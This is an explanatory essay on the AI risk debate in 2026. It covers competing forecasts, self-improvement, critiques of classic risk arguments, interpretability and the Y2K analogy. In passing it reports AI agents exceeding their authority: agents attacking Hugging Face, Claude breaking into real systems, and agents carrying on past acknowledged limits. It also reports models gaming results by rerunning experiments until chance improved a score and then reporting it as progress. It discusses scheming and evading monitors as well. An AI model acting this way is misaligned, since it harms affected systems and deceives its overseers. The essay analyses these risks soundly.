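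They are encouraged by fuzzers, programs that feed software many odd inputs until it breaks. Fuzzers have been better than humans at this for years and are free to download, yet defenders have gained more from them than attackers have. The comparison works well for misuse but less well for loss of control, because a fuzzer's user chooses its target, while OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face themselves. Still, patching a hospital's software makes it harder for both people and AI systems to break in.

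They now give more attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In 2025 they said they seldom discussed it because they thought outside bottlenecks would continue to limit it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote from July, called the framework correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement makes the future unlike the past. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put measuring progress towards self-improvement first on the agenda of a new research organisation. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and they count alignment as one of many defences. But they have now stated a condition under which their position might fail, which makes it easier to test.

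### The reply from those who expect rapid change

The most direct reply is that AI's slow effects now are weak evidence about its later ones. *AI is not normal technology* grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Electricity never improved its own generators, but if AI can do AI research, its past rate of progress may be a bad guide to its future rate.

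*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), from the American policy think tank FAI, predicts that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems that run around the clock. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and others describe where this might lead in *AI 2027*, a scenario published two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They expect progress to speed up sharply once AI automates AI research.

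A standard formula from computing shows why both sides care so much about full automation. Suppose AI does part of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old speed:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − share of the work that AI does)

If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. The last few percent matter far more than the first fifty. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that some of the remaining work will be hard to automate for a long time, because it involves waiting for real-world results. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect AI to automate that part too.

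### What both sides accept

In July 2025 members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen revised until it fitted their views. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* appeared that November. By "strong AGI" they mean AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as the best people, and does virtually everything faster and more cheaply. They agree that:

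- AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and would not be normal if companies built and deployed strong AGI within a decade.
- AI systems may match or beat experts on most current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, and even then AI may still fail at simple chores such as booking a flight.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet, and its spread through the economy is generally good.
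- Alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none enough power to cause a catastrophe.
- AI should not run critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres on its own.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures, admit independent auditors and protect whistleblowers, and governments need their own technical experts.
- A rapid improvement in AI that a company kept secret would be dangerous, perhaps catastrophically so.

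This is a good deal for supposed opponents to share. Anyone who cites Narayanan and Kapoor as a reason to stop funding alignment research has misread them. The camps part over what happens later:

| Question | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 | Not soon, and only after long feedback from real use |
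| What follows if AI automates AI research? | Very fast progress, perhaps to superintelligence | Other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | On some tests, how near automated AI research is | Little about jobs, many of which people will do better for at least 50 years |
| Will AI become reliable at everyday chores? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |
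| Can people control very advanced AI that is not aligned? | Other controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman | Other controls will help to manage it |

When Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, their median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November, all three had moved their dates two to four years later.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander sees no reason why evolution on the savannah should have left people near the limit of either skill. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people with good data and simple tools already forecast nearly as well as possible, because the remaining uncertainty is due to chance. According to a commenter under *Is AI as normal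 technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his view.

### The evidence of 2026

AI now helps substantially with AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

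We can't put the 46% into the formula above, because it covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. In a companion piece from September, OpenAI warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than such measures suggest. People there still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. But the company said it had met its goal of an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028.

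METR has tried to measure how much AI speeds up AI progress, in a report that Anthropic commissioned. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would previously have risen in two years, and that help from AI explained about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it had been. METR called the estimate very uncertain. Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, redacted the most useful evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

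Tests of whole research projects favour Narayanan and Kapoor. In an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gains once the researchers allowed for its slowness, and Fable 5's achieved none. Both models reran almost identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, then reported it as progress. Newer models that had probably learned the paper in training still failed to match its technique.

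This was one technique, and Owen and Bye say recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. Kapoor and colleagues report a similar result from their own project, in which expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that leading agents produced. They see a large and growing gap between tasks with a clear test of success, where AI improves quickly, and open-ended tasks.

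The year's many mathematical results only partly fit that description. Mathematics is about as verifiable as research gets, because a computer can check every line of a proof. But finding the proof may still take new ideas, and the Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved since 1859. Both camps had expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann proof, so defenders of that forecast can argue over "independently", but in mathematics it already looks too cautious. That counts against both camps, though more against the one that expected slower progress.

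The economy has changed much less. Thompson, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, wrote in May that American growth was average, unemployment was under 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. These totals don't show whether firms would have created more jobs without AI. They are also weak evidence for either view, because both sides expected ordinary effects before strong AGI. If wages and output still look normal several years after AI can run whole research projects, Narayanan and Kapoor will have much stronger evidence.

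### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

After Jacob Coxon's resignation, Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complained that safety worries had "completely hijacked" public discussion of AI, as they seemed to do at least once a year. The complaint goes back to 2023, when a *Nature* editorial and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru made versions of it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn it into an explicit argument:

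1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore it does distract them.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment than fear is. Executives dominated technology policy before anyone worried about superintelligence, and they usually played down risks. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills against deepfakes but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention is fixed, since requiring companies to test their models could reveal bias as well as more dangerous faults, though they accept that there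 may be some tradeoffs.

One member of the team works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so readers may want evidence from other sources. The examples are also weak evidence about cause, because interest in present harms may have grown alongside fear of extinction but less than it would have without that fear.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about immediate harms, which was much greater throughout. This agrees with the surveys in which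 AI researchers named misuse and misinformation far more often than extinction.

That is good evidence against the claim that fear of one danger drives out fear of another in people's minds. But a newspaper's front page and a parliament's afternoon hearing have limited room, so one danger can still take attention from another there. An experiment with a few headlines can't show the effect of reading them for years. The *Nature* editorial also argued that stories of all-powerful AI encourage countries to race for it, which the experiments did not test. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, as Sinha reports. The idea of such power plainly excited him, but it is hard to say whether he got that idea from people who warn about such AI or from companies that sell it.

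If someone showed that concern about existential risk distracts from present harms, people who are worried about the risk would have a reason to talk about it differently, and perhaps to support measures that help with both present harms and existential risk.

### Is human weakness the real danger?

Another argument starts from the observation that AI does harm when people build it carelessly, use it badly or fail to regulate it. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction, AI poses an existential risk only if such human frailties are present. Reducing them would therefore reduce the risk, and society has other good reasons to reduce them, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence.

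The observation is mostly right, but the conclusion does not follow. If every bad outcome counts as frailty once we trace it back far enough, the first premise is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. Someone has to work out which weaknesses matter most, and that may require studying the extreme scenarios dismissed in the argument. For example, Claude broke into real systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Connecting a test to the internet by mistake is an ordinary human error, and only people who know what the model might do with the connection would see it as urgent.

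Swoboda and colleagues add that some frailties may be beyond repair. Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely about the risk that at least one of them must be badly wrong, which gives some reason to doubt anyone's ability to manage it.

### How many chances to stop?

The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to an all-powerful, malevolent and tamperproof computer was "don't build one". The AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues made the longer case in 2023. A superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy ran without them, and it would need weapons to kill on a large scale. People could therefore stop at several checkpoints:

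1. They could decide not to build it.
2. They could keep control of the resources it needs.
3. They could refuse to automate the entire economy.
4. They could keep it away from weapons of mass destruction.
5. They could switch it off.

Swoboda and colleagues think only the first offers much hope. They argue that a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, hack its way to weapons and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence and has little bearing on the less capable systems that would come first. People could learn from the failures of those systems while the systems were still easy to stop.

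How much governments could learn depends on how quickly AI is developed and deployed. Suppose they take 18 months to notice a danger, pass a law and enforce it. They could do this six times if ten years separate the first clearly dangerous system from one that nobody can stop, but not even once if the gap is six months. If automated research moves as fast as Christiano expects, later checkpoints might pass before anyone could use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow deployment, which would leave years to use them.

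Time helps only if people use it. If each of the five checkpoints had an independent 50% chance of stopping a dangerous system, about 3% of such systems would get past them all. But the chances are probably not independent. All five checkpoints could fail together if tests miss a danger or if every company fears the same rival, and in the worst case 50% of dangerous systems would get through. Adding more checkpoints of the same kind would not help much.

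Responses to warnings have been mixed. Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter. In 2026 OpenAI did pause some work after the Hugging Face attack, and later cancelled a model that failed its safety standard. Governments had been slower. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, by mid-2026 the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on audits, transparency and protection for safety researchers, which both camps support. OpenAI's decisions show that a company will sometimes act on a warning about its own product, but not what it would do if it thought that stopping would let a rival build superintelligence first.

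## Which ideas in AI safety have already been revised or dropped?

The case for worrying about AI took shape between about 2000 and 2015, when nobody had anything like ChatGPT to study. Its main authors were Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleagues at MIRI and Nick Bostrom. They had to guess how people would build advanced AI, and some of their guesses were wrong. How they and their successors handled those mistakes is some evidence of how much to trust the rest of the case.

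The early writers usually pictured a program that combined a utility function, a formula that scored every possible outcome, with a powerful search for the actions that would lead to the highest score. Programmers would write the formula, and they might get only one try, because the program could rewrite its own code and become superintelligent before anyone noticed a mistake. Human values are complicated, so the formula would leave something out, and the machine would sacrifice whatever was missing.

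Developers build language models differently, without writing a formula for the model's goals. They train a network to predict huge amounts of human writing, then train it further on people's ratings and on tasks that a computer can grade.

| Early expectation | What happened | Where the idea stands |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers will write an AI's goal as an explicit formula | Training shapes behaviour, and nobody can simply read off the goals | Mostly dropped |
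| Machines will not use language well until they nearly match people at science | Chatbots wrote fluently years before they could do original research | Wrong |
| One program will suddenly improve itself | Whole companies use AI to speed up AI research | Revised, and still disputed |
| Human values are too complex to specify | Models answer everyday moral questions sensibly | Weakened |
| An AI may understand what people want and not care | Some agents have carried on after writing that they were probably exceeding their authority | Unresolved |

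### Barnett's challenge

Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that MIRI's researchers should have become more hopeful once models could answer moral questions. He divides alignment into the problem of specifying a function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and the problem of getting a powerful AI to care about maximising it. He thinks GPT-4 went a long way towards solving the first, because people can describe an outcome, ask whether it is good, and usually get a reasonable answer. Programmers could in principle use those answers instead of writing the function themselves.

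Barnett argues that people can consult a model's judgement now, before anyone has built a superintelligence. A dangerous machine's understanding of human values would be no use to its makers, because the machine could lie or stay silent. He accepts that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human welfare.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He distinguishes a machine's beliefs, which should become more accurate as it gets smarter, from its preferences, which need not improve. In his view, the complexity of human values mattered because it made the machine's preferences harder to get right.

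### What the early writers said

Several early passages support Barnett. In an essay on wishes, Yudkowsky imagined someone who wants their mother out of a burning building but wishes only for her to be further from its centre. The genie obeys by throwing her out. "You failed to ask for what you really wanted," Yudkowsky wrote, so the problem is a badly specified goal. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for fictional AI, and thought the most important work was "designing an effective value learning process" and connecting the machine's search to the resulting objective.

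Other passages support Yudkowsky. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, warned that the programmer's flawed formula would still drive the machine "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values". MIRI's 2017 technical agenda contains both ideas within a few paragraphs. It says that being "smart enough to figure out the intended goals" is not enough, since people know why evolution made sex pleasurable and use contraception anyway. It also calls writing out the operators' intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks", and proposes that the machine learn them from data, as programs learn to recognise cats.

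MIRI described two obstacles, and each side remembers the one that supports its view. The second has also changed. As Barnett points out, Bensinger feared a machine that would follow its formula too faithfully. People now worry more that training will give a system goals that nobody chose, even if people describe the right goals well.

If both problems must be solved, the chance of success is:

P(success) = P(people specify the right target) × P(the AI pursues it, if they do)

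If success requires solving both specification and one other problem, and each has an illustrative, independent 50% chance of being solved, the probability of success is 25%. If language models raise the chance for specification to 90% and nothing else changes, the probability of success rises to 45%. Barnett is therefore right that good news about specification should make a pessimist more hopeful, unless something else got worse.

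Yudkowsky called the success of deep learning "a huge update against alignment success" because its networks are so opaque, and he counted the central role of language models as only a small update in favour. If opacity cut the second chance from 50% to 28%, the total would be back at about 25%. An honest pessimist could therefore end up with the same number as before, but so could someone determined never to change it, and readers can't tell the two apart from the number alone.

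The practical value of Barnett's "function" is also uncertain. One commenter on the essay objected that a programmer could just as well phone a stranger and ask what is good, which nobody thinks would solve alignment. Others replied that the stranger would be slow and know nothing about the decision, while developers could build a language model into the AI system itself. A more serious problem is that a powerful search for high scores will tend to find strange cases where the scores are wrong. A model could judge a million ordinary situations well and still fail in these cases. Another commenter thought that current models already care about people's preferences, but that it is unclear whether they will continue to when they run for a long time under much stronger pressure to succeed.

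### Critics from inside the field

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had raised broader doubts in a 2020 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thought people had examined the classic arguments surprisingly little, given how many careers rested on them. He objected that they relied on a single system leaping far ahead of the rest of the world. If progress is gradual, people will see smaller failures first. He also objected that they treated a machine's abilities and goals as separate, so that developers might finish the first and botch the second. In machine learning, the same training shapes both, and nobody would consider a cleaning robot finished if it smashed vases.

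The events of 2026 only partly fit this second objection. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, much as a manufacturer would hold back the robot. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were highly skilled despite behaving badly. Garfinkel still thought the risk deserved more work and money than it was getting.

Katja Grace, who runs the surveys of AI researchers, found a more specific weakness, in Yudkowsky's 2009 argument that human value is fragile. He had argued that if boredom were left out of an AI's values, the AI might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated forever. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares this to drawing a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory might do that, but programs trained on photographs almost never do. Grace suspects that people remembered Yudkowsky's conclusion from a time when the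 plan seemed closer to writing values down by hand, and didn't revise it for deep learning. For a trained system, what matters is how much harm small errors do.

Grace allowed for one large exception, which is that training might produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values, in which case its real values could be almost anything. She called the items on her list gaps, not refutations, and thought people could probably fill some of them.

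Alex Turner's criticism was harsher and extended to his own work. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he described alignment research as partly founded on confused ideas and regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on his theorems about power-seeking. He blamed a mistake that he also found in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had written that reinforcement learning looked unpromising because it tends to produce systems that seek to maximise their reward, and a clever one would take control of the reward signal itself. Turner answered that the reward is only a number the training algorithm uses to decide how strongly to reinforce what the system has just done. The system need not want the number or even know about it. Reinforcement learning later became one of the best tools for making chatbots behave well.

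Turner also thinks loose vocabulary has hidden gaps between examples and the conclusions people draw from them. For example, a boat-racing program circled for points because its developers had directly rewarded circling. People cite it as a preview of an AI that decides by itself to chase its reward signal, but that behavior would need a different cause.

Commenters defended Bostrom with some success. They said he had in mind systems that keep learning as they act and plan for the long term, while Turner was thinking of chatbots. One argued that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, does aim at reward because it searches through possible moves, but Turner disagreed even in that case. Another accepted Turner's main point, that more pretraining plus light feedback probably won't create a schemer, but thought the chance was nearer 5% than 0.1% and called that "hardly hugely reassuring".

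Turner still worried that people would turn models into agents and give them large projects, that companies would hand decisions to AI because their rivals did, and that governments would misuse AI. When a reader asked about training a system for a very long time to pursue outcomes in many settings, he agreed that this could be dangerous: "You train for agency, you might well get agency." Developers have since moved a long way in that direction, so their systems are less and less like the ones he found reassuring.

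Joe Carlsmith, whose 2022 report sets out the power-seeking argument, mostly stands by the old concerns. He joined the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2019 to test a set of beliefs that somebody had summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) calls this focus prescient, but he was judging his own team's work, so his verdict is weak evidence that the beliefs are true. His new job is better evidence of how the field has changed. He went to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that describes it, work that would have made little sense to people who expected to write a machine's values as a formula.

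### Are neural networks as opaque as people thought?

The latest reversal concerns the opacity that Yudkowsky found discouraging. A network consists of many small units called neurons that each compute a number and pass it on. Researchers in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, had hoped that each neuron stood for one thing, but in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, they found one that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars.

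The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons wherever they don't interfere. If that were so, researchers would learn little from studying single neurons. Many instead trained a second model to separate the concepts in the first, and studied the second model.

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find the original evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. In his new explanation, the famous neuron that responds to both cats and cars is detecting a V shape they share (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review). His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes retraining InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last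 layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. Networks with less room used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things.

Cammarata then looked at Qwen3-32B, a downloadable language model, and counted the positive and negative halves of each neuron's activity separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He warns that his percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and how much weak activity is included, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

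Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what a neuron adds to the model's output. Earlier work had mostly studied what makes a neuron active. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" in response to both a question about password cracking, for the tool John the Ripper, and a question about the Bible, for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by the questions that activate it, the neuron would seem to mix unrelated concepts. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

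Being able to read individual neurons is still far from understanding a whole model, partly because models are so large. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. In the one model whose sparsity they measured, switching off all but the strongest 320 of every 4,096 neurons in the parts they tested raised prediction error by only 2.9%.

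The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai then applied the same limit on error to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). Bigger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose about twentyfold. Each neuron may be easy to describe, but explaining a single prediction in a bigger model requires following far more of them.

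The two best-known interpretability teams have stopped treating a complete explanation as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, explained in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that it now judges its research on tasks with measurable results. Anthropic's team announced on 3 December 2026 that it had shifted in the same direction over the past year. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved and detecting bad intentions that it doesn't write down.

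Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding the inner workings of AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. Lindsey's reasons for the less ambitious goal are mostly about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written text will miss more.

### Self-correction, or a conclusion in search of reasons?

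This history can look like a healthy field at work, with researchers publicly acknowledging wrong guesses, including their own. A critic could argue that the belief that AI will kill everyone has stayed the same while the reasons for it changed, so perhaps it never depended on them. Twenty years ago the reason was that programmers would leave something out of a formula, and now it is that training rewards cheating.

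People can replace all their reasons for a true conclusion and still keep it. For centuries, people believed that bad air from swamps caused malaria. Avoiding swamps did protect them, but only because mosquitoes lived there. They also had direct evidence for avoiding swamps, since they could see that people who lived nearby fell ill. Nobody has seen an AI take over a society, so the case for existential risk depends much more on its reasons, and losing one of them should weaken it more.

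The reasons for concern have also changed less than the critic suggests. *AI risk, new executive summary*, an early bullet-point summary of the case, contains both the outdated worry about programming an AI with safe goals and the claim that a dangerous AI "would be motivated to seem safe in any controlled training setting". The second is close to what researchers fear about today's models, so they did not invent that fear to replace the outdated one.

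If people worried about AI risk never counted any result as good news, that would be a sign that their conclusion was fixed. To be consistent, someone who would be alarmed by a discovery should be at least a little reassured when researchers fail to make it. The record is mixed. Turner lowered his estimate of the risk from scheming when he rejected an argument for it. Several concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also lowered their forecasts of catastrophe. Yudkowsky accepted some good news about language models but said the bad news about deep learning outweighed it.

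The field's average opinion could stay constant for decades even if every member responded sensibly to evidence, because people who stop believing in the danger often move to other work and newcomers who believe in it take their place. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask the same people every few years, including those who have left the field, how likely they think an existential catastrophe from AI is and what their main reasons are.

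Current interpretability research could show whether people revise their views on AI risk when the evidence changes. Yudkowsky gave the opacity of neural networks as a major reason for his pessimism in 2023, before anybody knew how Cammarata's research would turn out. If the networks prove to be readable, and this makes it possible to check a model's goals, people who grew more pessimistic because of opacity should become more hopeful by a comparable amount. If they say instead that it makes no difference, the critic will have a good case that opacity was never their reason. If Cammarata turns out to be wrong, researchers who became more optimistic after reading his essay should return to their earlier views.

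## If no catastrophe comes, will that show safety work was unnecessary?

If AI causes no catastrophe this century, sceptics will probably say this proves them right, and safety researchers will probably say their work prevented one. The outcome would be consistent with both explanations, and with two others.

| What happened | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The danger was never real | Highly capable systems don't try to take control, even with little safety training and a good opportunity |
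| The danger was real, but ordinary development removed it | Companies fix dangerous behaviour because it also annoys customers, and the fixes keep working as systems improve |
| Safety work prevented the catastrophe | Copies of a system trained without a safety technique attempt serious harm, while copies trained with it don't |
| The danger was real, and people were lucky | Records show near-misses that ended for reasons nobody had planned |

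Safety work may be hard to distinguish from ordinary development. LeCun, for instance, regards better sandboxes as simply good engineering. An experiment can show that a technique works, but historians would still have to ask whether companies would have adopted it anyway.

Successful prevention also leaves little sign that anything needed preventing. In a KSJD radio interview, *Y2K looking back on the bug that wasn't* (2024), the historian Zachary Loeb remarked that when people do what a crisis requires, others often remember the crisis as a joke. But the same lack of evidence can make useless work hard to criticise. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin pointed out that officials could always credit a quiet outcome to their own programme.

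### How much survival would tell us

Survival would favour the sceptics only slightly, as the forecasts from the 2023 adversarial collaboration imply. Suppose someone gives a credence of 50% to each camp's median view, a 20% risk of catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.12% risk. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence, then works like this:

1. The worried view gives survival an 80% chance, so the chance that this view is right and people survive is 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40.
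2. The sceptical view gives survival a 99.88% chance, so the chance that this view is right and people survive is 0.5 × 0.9988 = 0.4994.
3. The total chance of survival is 0.40 + 0.4994 = 0.8994.
4. After survival, the credence in the worried view is 0.40 ÷ 0.8994 = 44.5%.

Decades without a catastrophe would therefore lower this person's credence in the worried view by only 5.5 percentage points. A catastrophe would raise it to 99.4%, but might leave no one alive to revise their view.

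A commenter on the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog gave a reason to treat survival as even weaker evidence of safety. Only people on planets that escaped destruction can look back, so they will see a record of safety however great the danger was. If survival therefore counted for nothing as evidence, the credence would stay at 50%. The argument applies to extinction, but not to a loss of control that left people alive to notice it.

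Survival is equally weak evidence about safety work. Suppose, for illustration, that the worried view's 80% chance of survival consists of 30% for ordinary development, 30% for safety work and 20% for luck. After survival, someone who began undecided should have a credence of 0.5 × 0.30 ÷ 0.8994, or about 17%, that safety work prevented a catastrophe, and 11% that luck did.

Events along the way could matter much more. After survival, the odds on the worried view are 0.40 to 0.4994, or about 0.8 to 1. To take account of another observation, we multiply these odds by how much more strongly the worried view predicted it. Imagine a serious near-miss, in which an AI system holds a power grid for a week against its operators' efforts. If the worried view gave this a 50% chance and the sceptical view 5%, the odds after it happened would be 0.8 × 50/5, or 8 to 1, which is a credence of 89%. The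 expectations in this table are all invented:

| Observation, in a century without catastrophe | Chance on the worried view | Chance on the sceptical view | Credence in the worried view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious near-miss | 50% | 5% | 89% |
| No serious near-miss | 50% | 95% | 30% |
| Alignment proves easy | 10% | 60% | 12% |
| Alignment proves hard | 90% | 40% | 64% |

We can't simply multiply these rows together, because near-misses are less likely if alignment is easy. "Easy" also has to mean easy with methods that companies would have used anyway. Otherwise, the success of safety research would count as evidence that it was unnecessary. Both camps would also have to state their expectations in advance, or sceptics could dismiss every near-miss as bad engineering and worried people could attribute every quiet decade to luck.

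### The year-2000 problem

In the 1990s many computer programs still stored years as two digits because memory had once been expensive. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, gives the example of a program that subtracts 50 from 00 and calculates that someone born in 1950 is −50 years old. The program might then carry on, fill a database with errors or crash, and it was nearly impossible to predict which.

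Americans spent about $100 billion on the problem, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), and one estimate of the worldwide cost was $500 billion. Hundreds of things went wrong in the new year, but none caused serious disruption. For example, some Medicare payments were late, and some credit card companies billed customers twice.

Quiggin reports that countries that had prepared much less were also evidently unaffected by computer failures. In Italy, for example, the official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and a British task force advised travellers to avoid the country around New Year. He reports that unprepared schools and small businesses had few problems either. He concludes that most of the money was wasted, and thinks that, outside a few critical systems, people should have waited to see what broke and then fixed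 it.

The comparison between countries has weaknesses. The Senate committee thought that late starters had learned from American experience, that multinational companies had made their host countries better prepared, and that many organisations had set their clocks back. When the research company IDC put the cost of Y2K hype at $70 billion, the chairman of New Zealand's Y2K commission objected that IDC was relying on countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which depended less on technology, as Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald. Quiggin replies that Italy was full of computers, and that less advanced countries should have suffered most because they relied on older programs. He adds that if borrowing American experience was enough, Australia could have done the same. That is a fair point about Australia, but some country still had to gain the experience before others could borrow it.

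The people who did the Y2K repairs were sure the work mattered. John Koskinen, who led the US effort, testified that he didn't know anyone working on it who doubted they had avoided a major risk (Star Tribune, *20 years ago today, Y2K came and went harmlessly*). Martyn Thomas (2017), who led Deloitte's international Y2K services, also credits the repairers with making the consequences much milder. They knew the systems best but also had the most reason to believe their work had been worthwhile.

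Y2K precautions were probably necessary for some systems and excessive for others. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts, to fail. Later tests suggested 0.001%. Nobody knows how much of the money was spent on useful repairs, partly because governments hardly tried to find out. According to Quiggin, Australia's effort cost an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, but the official account of it was 17 pages long and contained no cost-benefit analysis.

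Y2K is a poor guide to AI because everyone knew what the fault was and when it would cause failures. The damage would also have been mostly local, so Australians could learn from Italy, which had prepared less. If one company's superintelligence took control of the world, countries that had taken precautions would lose as much as those that hadn't, and nobody could compare them afterwards. Waiting to fix problems until they appear is sensible with a payroll program, and perhaps with an AI system that cheats on tests, but it can't work for a failure that people can't reverse.

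### Gene splicing and Asilomar

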